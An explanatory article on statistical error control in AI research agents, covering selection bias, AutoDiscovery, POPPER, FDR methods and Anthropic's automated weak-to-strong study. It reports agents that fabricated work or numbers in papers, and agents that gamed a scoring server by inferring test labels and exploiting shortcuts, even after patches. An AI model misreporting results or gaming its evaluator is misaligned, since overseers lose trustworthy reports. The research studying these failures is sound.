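Ning and colleagues then compared keeping the winning program with implementing its idea again. For each task, they had five programs per idea. They chose the idea with the highest average score, kept its best program, and measured that program on separate data. They used twelve new programs per idea to measure how well the idea itself performed.

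| Average gain over the standard classifier | Limited agent | Longer session |
|---|---|---|
| Winning program, on the data used to choose it | 0.7 points | 1.5 points |
| Winning program, on separate data | 0.5 points | 0.8 points |
| New programs for the same idea | 0.1 points | 0.35 points |

Fresh data alone would not have corrected the overstatement, because the winning program really was better than the standard classifier. But much of its advantage came from details that the idea did not specify, and some came from not crashing, since a crash counted as a 10% loss of accuracy.

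The gaps behind these averages varied widely between tasks. The median gap between the winning program and new ones was only 0.02 to 0.03 points. Among programs that followed their specification, removing a single task reduced the average gap for the longer sessions from 0.33 to 0.01 points. The study's main tests found no clear evidence that averaging five implementations picks better ideas than trying each idea once. The two methods did equally well on 8 of the 18 tasks for one type of agent and 11 for the other, so the tests had little data for detecting a difference.

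Variation between programs can also make a good idea look bad. Suppose implementations of an idea raise accuracy by 0.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of one point. If the gains are normally distributed, a single implementation will show no gain 31% of the time, and the average of five will show none 13% of the time. An idea that lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on average, with the same spread, will appear to help equally often. A search that promotes an idea after one success and drops it after one failure will therefore promote some bad ideas and drop some good ones. Dropping a good idea is harder to correct, because the search collects no more data on it.

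Ning and colleagues saw this trade-off even with five implementations per idea. When they required the chosen idea to beat the standard classifier, the share of tasks on which they promoted a harmful idea fell from 33% to 17% for the limited agents and from 22% to 11% for the longer sessions. But they then rejected a helpful idea on 28% of tasks for the limited agents and 17% for the longer sessions. A failed attempt is therefore stronger evidence against the program than against the idea it implements.

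### Do newer models solve the problem?

Newer models have since overtaken the ones Luo and colleagues tested. Lu and colleagues found that The AI Scientist's papers improved with newer models and with more experiments per paper. The scores came from an automated reviewer that agreed with conference decisions roughly as well as human reviewers agree with each other. But more experiments also give the system more results to choose from, and higher scores for the finished papers don't show whether the research was better or the selection was luckier. Automated reviewers can also score papers higher than people do. Those that Schmidgall and colleagues used gave Agent Laboratory's papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while people gave them 3.8.

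In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), nine AI agents each wrote follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems. The original scientists set the standards, and none of the 135 papers met them all. An integrity check failed 114 papers, most often because they reported work that the agents had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs. GPT-6-Astra passed the check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six, Claude Opus 5.5 on four, and the other six agents on none. This suggests that the best agents have made real progress, although GPT-6-Astra was also the judge.

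In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company judge 30 of the papers again. It passed twice as many as the first judge but ranked the companies' agents in the same order. They also found that the papers almost never failed checks for overt cheating, such as leaking test data. In a sample of 256 numerical claims, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. An auditor who only searches the files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors.

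Agents also misread their own results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyzed logs from agents that were trying to train a small language model faster or improve a chip design. Only 16% of the results that agents called improvements in the first task, and 29% in the second, beat the best earlier result in the same run. Later experiments built on 91% of these supposed improvements in the first task and 52% in the second. In the chip task, 20% of the results that agents described as no improvement were new bests. The correct scores were in the logs, so noise cannot explain these mistakes.

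Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents gave up on ideas too early. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 six days for each of two questions from unpublished papers, whose authors then reviewed the results. In both projects, the agent abandoned its most ambitious aims within ten hours. It rejected hypotheses after testing them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, and presented weak negative results as substantive findings. The reviewers rejected both of the agent's papers. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems.

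None of these studies repeats the experiment with reversed test scores on newer models. Better models may write fewer faulty programs and follow instructions more reliably, but any selector that can see test scores can still use them.

### What to ask for

A reader of an AI-written paper should first ask for the full log. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes that the log contain every candidate, its evaluation results, each decision to keep or drop it, any human intervention, and a link from each claim to its evidence. Such records appear to help auditors. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors were more accurate when working from a system's structured records than from other agents' logs. Developers usually provide code, which is not enough on its own. Of the 24 systems in *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), 83% had released code,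 but only 38% had released random seeds or logs of their runs.

The reader also needs the number of branches and the rule for choosing among them, which 67% of those systems disclosed. The count should include abandoned runs and finished papers that nobody submitted. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 case study, InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher corrected for this selection.

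A claim about an idea needs several independent implementations, including the ones that failed, and a claim about an AI system needs several complete runs. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* that a coding agent's benchmark score could change by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which single run they used. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that detecting the benefit of a model upgrade on one task required about 21 runs of each version, and telling different agents apart required 39 to 113.

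When the budget is limited, new implementations are often more useful than more seeds. In Ning and colleagues' study, writing and checking a program took about three times as long as running it once. They estimated that a second seed per program would have been worthwhile only if writing and checking had taken about 10 or more times as long as a run.

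## Systems that search for hypotheses, with and without error control

An agent that writes machine-learning papers usually has a score to raise, such as accuracy. A system that looks for new findings has no obvious score, so its designers must choose what the search rewards. AutoDiscovery, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), rewards results that shift a language model's beliefs. POPPER, from researchers at Stanford and Harvard, tests one hypothesis at a time and rewards evidence that would be unlikely if the hypothesis were false. DISCO, from Google DeepMind, looks for patterns in the behaviour of AI models and limits the share of its reported patterns that are false.

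### AutoDiscovery and the reward for surprise

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. Its agents propose an analysis and a hypothesis about the outcome, write and run the code, and interpret the output.

The reward is Bayesian surprise, a measure of how far a result shifts a belief. To estimate the belief, the system asks a language model *n* times whether the hypothesis is true, first without the result and then with it. If the model answers "true" *k*₁ times before and *k*₂ times after, the average belief is

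(1 + *k*₁) / (2 + *n*) before, and (1 + *k*₁ + *k*₂) / (2 + 2*n*) after.

For example, if 24 of 30 answers are "true" before the analysis and 3 of 30 after it, the average belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45. The original version measured the distance between the two belief distributions and counted a surprise only when the average belief crossed 0.5, as it does here. A revision in February 2026 gave the model five levels of certainty instead of two and directly rewarded the change in average belief.

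The search builds a tree in which each node is a hypothesis. It starts at the top and moves down, choosing branches by the value of

share of surprises in the branch + *C* × √(2 ln *N*(parent) / *N*),

where *N* is the number of experiments in the branch, *N*(parent) is the number in the larger branch that contains it, and *C* sets how much the search explores. As in UCB1, the second term is a bonus for branches with few experiments. Once the search has picked a node, the language model reads all the experiments on the path to it and proposes a new one. The result then updates the counts for every node above.

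Agarwal and colleagues ran the system on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with a limit of 500 hypotheses per dataset. It found 5% to 29% more surprises than simpler search methods. They also asked people with postgraduate degrees in science or engineering what they believed about the hypotheses. About 67% of the system's surprises also surprised these people. When the search instead rewarded results that the model rated as surprising, interesting or useful, the figure was 11% to 21%. In a sample of 175 experiments on one dataset, annotators judged about 98% valid and about 98% correctly programmed.

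This is good evidence that AutoDiscovery runs sensible analyses and finds things people don't expect. But none of these checks tested whether a pattern would reappear in new data.

### Why surprising results need a second test

Surprising results are wrong more often than expected ones, even if every test is equally good. If the model's probabilities are well calibrated, they can serve as priors for calculating how likely a positive result is to be true. With 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, a positive result has a 99% chance of being true if the model gave the hypothesis a 90% chance, but only a 25% chance if the model gave it 2%.

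Surprises in the other direction, from supported to unsupported, have a similar problem. If the model gave an effect a 90% chance of existing and the test finds nothing, there is still a 65% chance that the effect exists, because missed effects outnumber absent ones. Agarwal and colleagues found more surprises in this direction than in the other.

The tree search can then build on a chance result. The system's instructions encourage analyses of subsets of the data, and new hypotheses in a branch draw on the results above them. Suppose two variables are unrelated, but by chance their association in the full dataset is 2.5 standard errors from zero. A random half of the same data will show a significant association in the same direction 39% of the time, compared with 2.5% for fresh data. Follow-up analyses can therefore seem to confirm a chance result, and any surprising results among them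 raise the branch's score.

The measure also does not correct for the number of hypotheses tested. With 500 tests at the 5% level and no real effects, about 25 would come out positive. The measure treats each of the model's answers as a new observation, although 30 answers about one analysis contain no more evidence than the analysis itself.

A simple remedy is to search one part of the dataset and test only the surprises on the rest. If the search produces 40 surprises, a Bonferroni correction for 40 tests is enough, however many hypotheses the system tried.

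Ai2 presents the system's output as leads for researchers to check. The main example in Ai2's *Introducing AutoDiscovery* (2026) comes from breast cancer data. Mutations in the gene TP53 appeared less often than expected among patients with mutations in another gene, PIK3CA, and the model's belief in this pattern rose from 0.50 to 0.82. The system suggested follow-up analyses to validate the finding. Several of its social science findings appeared in a peer-reviewed paper after independent verification. Users had generated more than 46,000 hypotheses by late May 2026. In September, Ai2 (2026) announced that a cancer institute would use the system on more of its data, with scientists judging which results are trustworthy. With so many hypotheses, that judgement has to include new tests, since a chance pattern can look as plausible as a real one.

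Some of the surprises are also redundant, though not false. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) let the model see related earlier findings before it gave its first belief. About 37% of the surprises then disappeared because those findings already implied them. Experts in neuroscience and social science also judged 25% to 30% of the surprises they examined to be redundant. Changing the reward alone did not help the search, but filtering out predictable hypotheses and favouring unfamiliar ones increased the number of remaining surprises by 31%.

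An outside comparison was less favourable to AutoDiscovery. In *StatefulDiscovery*, Chen, Liu and Yang (2026) tested five systems on 40 tasks, using the same language model and allowing up to 40 code runs per task. Another model scored how well the evidence supported each claim and how much the claim added to a basic analysis. Only 9.3% of AutoDiscovery's claims scored at least 4 out of 5 on both, compared with 12.3% for a plain coding agent and 24.5% for the researchers' own system, which keeps a record of rival explanations and unresolved doubts. AutoDiscovery had a much smaller budget than in its original evaluation, which allowed 500 hypotheses. A chance result could also score well if its analysis was sound, because the scores measure whether the analysis supports the claim.

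### Evidence that accumulates like winnings

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents POPPER, a system that tests hypotheses written in ordinary language. One example is "Gene ZAP70 regulates the production of Interleukin-2", an immune signalling molecule. POPPER tries to refute the null hypothesis that the gene has no such role. It is named after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science advances by trying to refute theories.

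In POPPER, one agent proposes a test of something that should be true if the null hypothesis is true. It receives the earlier tests, their p-values, and the data's table and column names, but not the data values. A second model rejects tests that seem irrelevant. Another agent then writes the code, runs the test and returns a p-value, which POPPER converts into an e-value.

An e-value is a measure of evidence that is never negative and has an expected value of at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. We can think of it as the payout from a $1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet makes no profit on average, and the chance of receiving $20 or more is at most 5%, because a higher chance would push the average payout above $1. A large payout is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

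Suppose three successive tests give e-values of 2, 4 and 3. A gambler who starts with $1 and stakes everything each time has $2, then $8, then $24. The product, 24, passes the threshold of 20 for a 5% error rate, although none of the three tests would have passed it alone.

The product stays valid because each bet is at best fair when the null hypothesis is true, whatever happened before. If the gambler has $8, the expected amount after the next bet is at most $8, however the gambler used earlier results to choose the next test. The expected final amount therefore cannot exceed the initial $1, even if the gambler decides when to stop by looking at the total. If a gambler who stops at $20 has probability *q* of reaching it, the expected final amount is at least 20*q* dollars. Since that cannot exceed $1, *q* is at most 5%.

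E-values therefore stay valid under optional stopping, as confidence sequences do and ordinary p-values do not.

Each bet needs new data, because multiplying an e-value of 5 by itself would give 25 from a single result. The gambler may stop while ahead but must count every losing bet.

POPPER converts a p-value to an e-value using the formula *e* = κ × *p*^(κ − 1), where the researcher fixes κ between 0 and 1 in advance. If κ is one half, this becomes 1/(2√*p*). A p-value of 0.05 then gives an e-value of only 2.2, and a single test needs a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20. In exchange for this stricter requirement, researchers can combine results and stop at any time.

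Huang and colleagues give this record for ZAP70:

| Test | p-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Does its protein bind to others in the Interleukin-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Does its activity rise and fall with the pathway's genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Do variants that change its activity also affect the pathway in immune cells? | no result | – |
| Do people with rare variants of it differ in related immune traits? | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

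The final product is half of what the three p-values would give with κ = 1/2, so POPPER apparently counted the missing result as a p-value of 1. The product still passed the threshold of 10 for the 10% error rate that Huang and colleagues used.

### How often POPPER was wrong

The researchers tested POPPER on DiscoveryBench, a collection of 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and on two sets of hypotheses about genes that regulate immune molecules. They created false hypotheses by shuffling columns of the data. POPPER could run up to three tests on each DiscoveryBench hypothesis and up to five on each gene hypothesis.

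| Method | False positives: DiscoveryBench, Interleukin-2, interferon-gamma | Power, in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10%, 8%, 9% | 64%, 58%, 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13%, 34%, 30% | 61%, 90%, 72% |
| Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31%, 26%, 17% | 74%, 80%, 65% |
| A coding agent without a sequence of tests | 8%, 0%, 0% | 38%, 1%, 2% |

POPPER kept its false positive rate close to the 10% target and detected far more true hypotheses than the plain coding agent. Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests and a fixed stopping point, produced too many false positives. Nine computational biologists who worked on the Interleukin-2 hypotheses had error rates and power similar to POPPER's, but POPPER was almost ten times faster. With so few people, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference in error rates or power.

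The guarantee depends on each test being relevant, meaning that if the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of the smaller test must be true as well. The second ZAP70 test shows how this can fail. ZAP70 and the genes of the Interleukin-2 pathway could be active in the same tissues because both are active in immune cells. They would then be correlated even if ZAP70 did not regulate Interleukin-2, and more data would make the wrong conclusion look more certain. The relevance check is meant to reject such tests, but it rated 85% of proposed tests as strongly implied by the main hypothesis, compared with 77% for human raters. Shuffling columns also breaks many of these misleading correlations, so the measured error rates may understate the problem in real data.

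Each p-value must also be valid given the earlier tests. This can fail if two tests use the same records, or if the language model learned from published work how the data would turn out. The model must also program competently. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, POPPER accepted 78% of the false Interleukin-2 hypotheses, compared with 8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3% for OpenAI's o1. Current models are far more capable and should make fewer programming mistakes, but they can still choose irrelevant tests. Among the POPPER failures that Huang and colleagues examined, the most common cause was misinterpreted p-values (36%), and 17% involved tests that the main hypothesis did not imply.

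### When hypotheses arrive one at a time

POPPER limits the error rate for each hypothesis, not the share of the hypotheses it accepts that are false. If 10% of the hypotheses it tests are true, then with 60% power and a 10% error rate, 60% of those it accepts would be false.

The standard way to control the false discovery rate, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, ranks all the p-values before setting a threshold. A search system doesn't have all the p-values in advance, because it often uses each result to choose the next hypothesis. Online methods instead decide on each hypothesis as it arrives. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) describes a complication with this approach. The set of discoveries can change after every test, so there is no single list whose error rate the method must control.

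Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, uses an online method called LORD, which works like a budget. The system spends a little on each test and earns more whenever it makes a discovery. The p-value threshold for test *t* is

α*ₜ* = γ*ₜ* × *W*₀ + (α − *W*₀) × the sum of γ*ₜ*₋*ⱼ* over earlier discoveries,

where α is the target false discovery rate, *W*₀ is the starting budget and *j* is the position of an earlier discovery. The γ values are fixed fractions that sum to at most 1 and shrink over time. Sargsyan illustrates the rule with five possible improvements to a classifier, a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005:

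| Test | p-value | Threshold | Discovery? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | no |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | no |
| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | no |

The second improvement would have passed the conventional 5% threshold. It fails under LORD, even though the first discovery had just raised LORD's threshold ninefold. Without any discoveries, LORD's threshold keeps falling, and by the hundredth test it would be about 0.000002. A search that starts with many bad ideas can therefore miss a good one later.

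The formula works because the thresholds never add up to more than α times the number of discoveries, or α if there are none. A false hypothesis passes with a probability equal to its threshold, so the thresholds of the false hypotheses add up to the expected number of false discoveries. Guaranteeing a limit on the share of discoveries that are false takes a more careful proof and some assumptions about independence.

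An agent can ignore a statistical rule in its instructions, so Sargsyan proposes building the rule into the software. Hypothesis tests go through a program that cannot run a test without updating the budget. A fixed script, rather than code written by the agent, loads the validation data and calculates the p-value. Each hypothesis gets its own validation cases, assigned before testing begins, so earlier results cannot reveal anything about them. While the agent's code is running, a sandbox removes the validation files from the file system that the code can access.

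In a simulation of 2,000 hypotheses, this design had a false discovery rate of about 1%, compared with 41% when every test used the 5% threshold. In a test of the sandbox, generated code could not read the validation files even when it had their exact location. But the released program does not yet run the sandbox automatically, and no sandbox can hide a public dataset that the agent can load from a software library. Sargsyan also used the proof checker Lean to verify parts of the mathematics. For the rule above, the checked proof covers a slightly different quantity, the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected discoveries. The guarantee for the usual false discovery rate still relies on the original written proof for LORD.

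The main drawback is the amount of data needed. If 10,000 validation cases are divided among 2,000 hypotheses, each hypothesis gets five. Sargsyan's test compares two programs case by case and calculates how often randomly swapping their results would produce an advantage at least as large. Five cases allow only 32 combinations of swaps, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.03, more than 100 times LORD's first threshold. A hypothesis would need at least 12 cases to have any chance of passing that threshold, and usually many more. Methods that reuse a test set safely, such as Thresholdout and REUSE, need fewer cases but restrict what the search can learn from those cases.

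### Finding patterns in the behaviour of AI models

Researchers also use search agents to study how an AI model behaves. The agent sends prompts to the model, reads the answers and reports a pattern. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a failure case, which is one bad answer, from a failure mode, which is a pattern linking a type of prompt to a type of answer. An agent that sees a few striking failure cases can easily report a failure mode that doesn't exist.

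They measured this on five tasks. Two were to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and prompts for which an image model draws cats of certain colours unusually often. The other three were about cautious wording, right-handed people and mirror images. After each search, they retested every reported pattern with 100 new queries. For five kinds of agent that relied on their own judgement, the estimated false discovery rate ranged from 40% to almost 100%.

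Adding a final statistical test brought the average false discovery rate down to about the 10% target, but the agents made 36% fewer true discoveries with the same number of queries. They used half their queries to search and the other half to test their findings. The test converted the results into e-values and applied a procedure called eBH. With *K* hypotheses and a target false discovery rate α, eBH finds the largest *k* for which the *k* largest e-values are all at least *K*/(*k*α), and accepts those *k* hypotheses. With ten hypotheses and a 10% target, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 100, but five discoveries need only 20 each. eBH controls the false discovery rate even when the hypotheses are closely related, as descriptions of one model's behaviour often are.

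Part of this loss occurs because eBH needs the number of hypotheses in advance. If the budget allows 100 but the search tests only 40, the required e-values are 2.5 times as high as they would be for 40 hypotheses. DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the number actually tested. In each round it picks a hypothesis, collects a new batch of answers and multiplies the resulting e-value into that hypothesis's running product. In the experiments, it stopped testing a hypothesis after three rounds or once the product reached 50, and applied eBH when the query budget ran out.

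Basing the threshold on the actual number of hypotheses tested could create a new bias. If a false hypothesis got a lucky result and the agent responded by testing fewer others, the luck would also lower the threshold that hypothesis had to pass. In the main version of DISCO, the component that chooses hypotheses is therefore given only the broad range each product of e-values falls in, without the model's answers or the exact e-values.

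Averaged over the five tasks, DISCO made more true discoveries than the other methods with the same guarantee, and kept the false discovery rate within the 10% target. The guarantee holds with a probability of about 97% on average, so the overall rate could reach about 13% if every discovery were false in the remaining 3% of cases.

Limiting only the error rate for each hypothesis also worked fairly well on the five tasks, but it failed in a simulation where real patterns were rare, as one would expect.

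DISCO assumes that the model does not change during the search and that each answer depends only on its own prompt. It does not allow the agent to revise a hypothesis and reuse the old data. Its findings apply only to the kind of prompts the system generates. A pattern in one agent's requests for pictures of cats may not appear in ordinary users' requests, and Madras and colleagues did not test whether it does.

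*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method for finding side effects of modifying a model. A language model compares answers from the original and modified versions and describes a difference. A second model then uses the description to judge answers to new prompts, without being told which version wrote them. The method keeps the descriptions that pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a target false discovery rate of 5%.

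In one experiment, the researchers gave a model 36 personas and looked for each one with prompts on other subjects. For almost 99% of these subjects, the search produced a description that passed the test, but the description matched the persona for only 65%. Most of the others described related traits in less specific terms. A description that passes therefore separates the two versions of the model but may not identify what the developers changed.

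### Proving that a behaviour exists and measuring how common it is

An auditor who searches for bad behaviour can prove that it exists with one verified case. If a model explains how to hide evidence of a crime after the auditor has tried 10,000 other prompts, the earlier attempts don't weaken the finding, because it isn't based on a p-value.

However, the reported failure must be real. If an automated judge wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, it will report about 50 false failures in 10,000 harmless answers. A search that optimizes for the judge's score will also steer toward answers that the judge wrongly flags. Verifying a failure therefore requires having a person or a different judge read the answer, and checking that the model produced it under the stated conditions.

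The auditor cannot work out how common the behaviour is from prompts chosen to elicit it. Suppose a search finds a type of prompt that produces the behaviour in 80 of 100 new attempts, which gives a fair estimate of about 80% for that type. Such prompts would cause about 800 failures per 100,000 conversations if they made up one in 100 conversations, but only about one failure if they made up one in 100,000. The audit results would be the same in both cases, so the auditor also needs to know how often such prompts occur in real use. Even then the estimate is a minimum, because prompts the search never tried may cause the same behaviour.

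Controlling the false discovery rate doesn't solve this problem either. A rate below 10% means that, on average, at least nine in ten reported patterns are real, but it doesn't measure how often the model behaves badly across conversations.

An auditor can measure frequency directly by randomly sampling real conversations. If 3,000 conversations contain no failures, the true rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would be missing from 74% of such samples, even though it would occur about 100 times a day in a service with a million daily conversations. Targeted searches are much better at finding these rare failures, but auditors still need random samples to estimate how often they happen.

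Targeted prompts can also distort comparisons between models. If an auditor searches for prompts that make model A fail and then gives the same prompts to model B, A will tend to look worse even if the two are equally safe. When an audit is the final test of several alignment methods, the auditor should finalize the prompts before seeing any of the resulting models, or search equally hard for failures in each model and test every model on the prompts from all the searches.

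## Automated research on training a strong model with a weak one

An optimizer can also search for alignment methods, which are ways of training AI systems to behave as people intend. Many of these methods rely on people judging a model's answers, so they may fail when models do work that people cannot check. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) proposed studying this problem with a small model in place of the person. The small model labels examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The hope is that the larger model already knows most of what it needs, so the flawed labels can bring out that knowledge without teaching it the mistakes.

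### Performance gap recovered

The experiment compares three accuracies on the same test cases: that of the weak teacher, that of the strong model after training on the teacher's labels, and that of the strong model after training on correct labels, which serves as a ceiling. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is

PGR = (strong model with weak labels − weak teacher) / (strong model with correct labels − weak teacher).

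Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A strong model that reaches 70% with weak labels has a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and a negative PGR means it does worse. Because PGR is divided by the gap between the teacher and the ceiling, a small gap magnifies noise. In this example, each percentage point of the strong model's accuracy changes the PGR by 0.05.

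When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when they also rewarded it for confidence in its own predictions. For predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, training without that reward usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

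Burns and colleagues also measured how much a method can gain from the correct labels. A valid method cannot use these labels, because nobody has them in the problem that the experiment stands for. When they broke this rule by stopping training at the point where the model did best on the correct test labels, PGR rose by about 0.05 on chatbot preferences and 0.15 on language tasks. Some of that gain may be noise, but some is probably real, because students that trained too long began to copy their teacher's errors. A search guided by PGR scores therefore gets help that a real supervisor could not give. Burns and colleagues also checked their own methods against correct labels many times, but they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

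### Nine agents and a scoring server

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The weak teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small open models. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. The agents chose their own experiments, posted findings to a shared forum and could copy each other's code.

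The researchers removed the correct labels from the agents' workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions for the test cases to a server, which returned the PGR. Agents could do this any number of times.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the company's summary of the study, reports that the agents reached a PGR of 0.97 in five days. They worked for 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the study's human researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods, the best of which reached 0.23. The agents were also free to invent new methods, so the comparison does not show how people would have done with the same freedom.

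Some of the agents' ideas are fairly easy to understand. One method, which had a PGR of 0.93, searches the strong model's internal activity for a signal of which reply is better, without using any labels. It then gives more weight to weak labels that agree with that signal, trains 16 copies of the model with different random seeds, and combines their predictions.

### A test set used for validation

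Wen and colleagues acknowledge that with unlimited scoring, "essentially our test set is a validation set". The 0.97 is therefore subject to the winner's curse.

In an extreme case they describe, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process. In the example with a 60% teacher and an 80% ceiling, suppose a method gives an average true accuracy of 70%, or a PGR of 0.50, and true accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Testing on 1,000 cases adds a sampling error with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If these errors are independent, an agent that tries 20 seeds and reports the best will report a PGR of about 0.66 on average.

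About 0.11 of the excess is luck with the test cases and would disappear on new ones. The other 0.05 is real, because the chosen model is somewhat better than average. But the agent could identify that model only because the server had the correct labels. Anyone who repeated the method with new seeds and no server should expect 0.50. If the chosen model trains the next generation, it can pass on the real advantage and perhaps some of the lucky answers.

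Using many seeds is not a problem in itself. The method that combines 16 copies doesn't need correct labels to choose among them.

Wen and colleagues also tracked the complexity of the agents' methods, since a method made of twenty stacked tricks may fit only one dataset. Complexity rose at first, then levelled off while PGR continued to rise. This is some evidence that the later gains did not come from stacking tricks, but it does not rule out lucky seeds, which can raise PGR without making a program longer.

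Wen and colleagues report that limiting the number of submissions suppressed the agents' exploits only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and still used the same exploits.

Looser limits on submissions also do little to reduce the bias from ordinary selection. If all candidates are equally good, cutting submissions from 1,000 to 100 reduces the top score's average overstatement only from 3.2 to 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. Restricting what each score reveals, as the Ladder leaderboard does, can help more. A later study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), acknowledges the same upward bias in the best of its roughly 150 scored methods, and kept one benchmark hidden from its agents.

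### Shortcuts around the weak teacher

Some agents got high scores without solving the problem. On mathematics and coding tasks, they bypassed the weak teacher by finding regularities in the data that revealed the right answers, or by checking the answers directly. Agents also inferred some test labels from changes in the score. The researchers had predicted none of this, and the agents found new shortcuts after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic states that the team detected and disqualified these entries.

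Disqualifying agents cannot remove the effect of honest selection, because an agent that reports the best of 100 legitimate ideas has broken no rule. Picking seeds is harder to classify, because each submission comes from a properly trained model but the choice among them depends on the correct labels.

| Source of a high score | Type | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky match with the test cases | Honest selection | New test cases |
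| Better seed, found through the scores | Selection that uses correct labels | New seeds, without access to scores |
| Regularity in the data that reveals answers | Shortcut | Data built in a different way |
| Answers checked directly | Shortcut | Reading the agent's code |
| Test labels worked out from the scores | Shortcut | New test cases |

A common safeguard is an out-of-distribution split, a set of test cases that differ systematically from the training data. The mathematics split used problems from a different source, and the coding split used harder problems from the same collection. Methods that exploited regularities in the data still did well on both, probably because the researchers changed the problems but built the examples in much the same way, so the regularities remained. Both splits also counted toward the score, so they were not an independent check.

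Wen and colleagues found the chat data harder to exploit, so they used it for the search and kept mathematics and code for testing the results.

### From chat to mathematics, code and a production model

The least demanding test of the 0.97 would be to score the same method on new chat data. The task and models would stay the same, so a drop would measure how much the search had benefited from luck with its test cases. Wen and colleagues say that the agents' ideas generalized well to held-out chat data, but they give no separate figure. They also use "held-out" for the test data used to score the search, so they may not have run an additional test.

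The researchers then applied two of the ideas to judging whether solutions to mathematics and code problems were correct. They could tune settings but not add or remove parts of a method. The best idea achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics. This is strong evidence that the search found a method that works, because a method whose chat score was due to luck should have done no better than ordinary methods, most of which scored about 0.2. Tuning may have raised the 0.94 slightly if the researchers used test scores to choose the settings.

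The same idea scored a PGR of 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned baseline. This drop is the transfer result most consistent with overfitting, since the agents had refined the method on chat data alone. It doesn't prove overfitting, because the teacher's accuracy, the ceiling and the difficulty of the problems differ between tasks, so PGR scores aren't directly comparable. The strong model's predictions before any training were also much weaker on code than on mathematics, so it may have had less knowledge for a method to bring out.

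The other idea scored 0.75 on mathematics but had a negative PGR on code, meaning the student did worse than its teacher. Wen and colleagues attribute this failure to the idea's heavy reliance on the strong model's untrained predictions. The result on mathematics supports their explanation, because a method that merely fitted accidents of the chat test set should have failed on both tasks. The idea seems to work where the strong model's untrained predictions are good, so the failure on code limits its use but doesn't suggest that the original finding was false.

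The last test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training systems. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues, in their more detailed account, identify it as a different method, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the method that reached 0.97.

The method first asks the untrained strong model which of two replies is better, using several wordings and showing the replies in both orders. It uses the strength of the model's preference and the teacher's confidence to estimate how likely each weak label is to be wrong, then trains the model on corrected probabilities. It then updates the estimates with the trained model's predictions and trains again.

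On a dataset of preferences about helpfulness, the best configuration improved Sonnet 4's result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That figure may be slightly too high because it is the best result among the configurations tried. Wen and colleagues found that the base model's preference for one reply over the other was too weak to correct many labels. They suspect an elicitation failure, meaning that their questions did not bring out all of the model's relevant knowledge. They had it answer with a single token, A or B, without reasoning first.

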